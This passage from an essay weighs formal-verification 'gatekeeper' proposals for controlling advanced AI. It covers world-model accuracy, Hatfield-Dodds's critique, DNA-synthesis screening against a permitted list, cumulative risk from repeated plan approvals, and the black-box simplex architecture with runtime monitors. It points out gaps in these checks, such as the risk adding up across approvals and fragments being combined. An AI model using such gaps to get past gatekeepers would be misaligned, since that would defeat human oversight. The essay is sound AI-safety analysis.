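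However, a cautious estimate can lead the gatekeeper to reject a plan that may be perfectly safe. If we knew only that slow pumping floods a high tank with probability at most 1/20, the bound for the two-hour plan would rise from 0.39% to 0.69%, enough for the gatekeeper to reject it. Someone also has to establish that the cautious figure is true of the real tank. Ammann's own example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which trained in a simulation that used three extra springs to model the soft rubber of the bat. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but, as she notes, its error had no certified bound, and a gatekeeper would need one.

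Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. I find this unconvincing, because a gatekeeper's model has to cover everything that could go wrong, while an attacker's only has to be good enough to find one plan that works. They also reply, more convincingly, that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them visible.

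Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, likes formal verification but thinks its advocates promise too much. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says of the world model and specification that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why. He also thinks even small language models, with a few billion parameters, are far too large to verify. A gatekeeper avoids that difficulty because it checks only the proposed plan.

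His main example is DNA synthesis. He estimates that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answered that he and Tegmark had in mind a machine that provably makes only the sequences on a list drawn up by a biosafety board. That is a far more realistic goal, although their 2023 paper did speak of designs that are "provably safe for humans". Checking a sequence against a list needs only EA. The remaining work is to protect the machine from tampering and to choose the list well, since a customer might join several permitted fragments into something dangerous.

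Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified tools could replace general AI agents. He argues that ordinary code will not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, and that anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next. He does support using AI to write verified software. ARIA's programme has since moved in that direction, which makes its aims easier to achieve but leaves the control of general agents largely to other methods.

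Dickson also objects that guarantees will cover short periods at best. Ammann answers that short guarantees can be useful if the system has to pass verification again before it continues. Repeated verification is not enough on its own, because the tank's gatekeeper could approve the same two-hour plan again and again, each time with a bound of 0.39%. If the drain stayed closed and each plan started from a normal level, the chance of a flood would reach one half after about 15 days. The specification therefore has to limit the risk per year, or over the system's lifetime, as well as the risk per plan.

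The black-box simplex architecture, which Ammann describes, pairs an advanced controller with a simple, trusted one. Before the advanced controller takes each action, the verifier checks whether the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety afterwards. If the check fails, the simple controller takes over. Each check covers only a few steps, but "the simple controller can still keep this system safe" is an invariant, so induction extends the guarantee to the whole run. A runtime monitor can also hand control to the simple controller when measurements no longer match the model, provided it detects the mismatch in time.

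Switching off the pump is an easy fallback for the tank. An action that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a pathogen's design, has no such fallback, and the gatekeeper would need a model of what people might do with the design.
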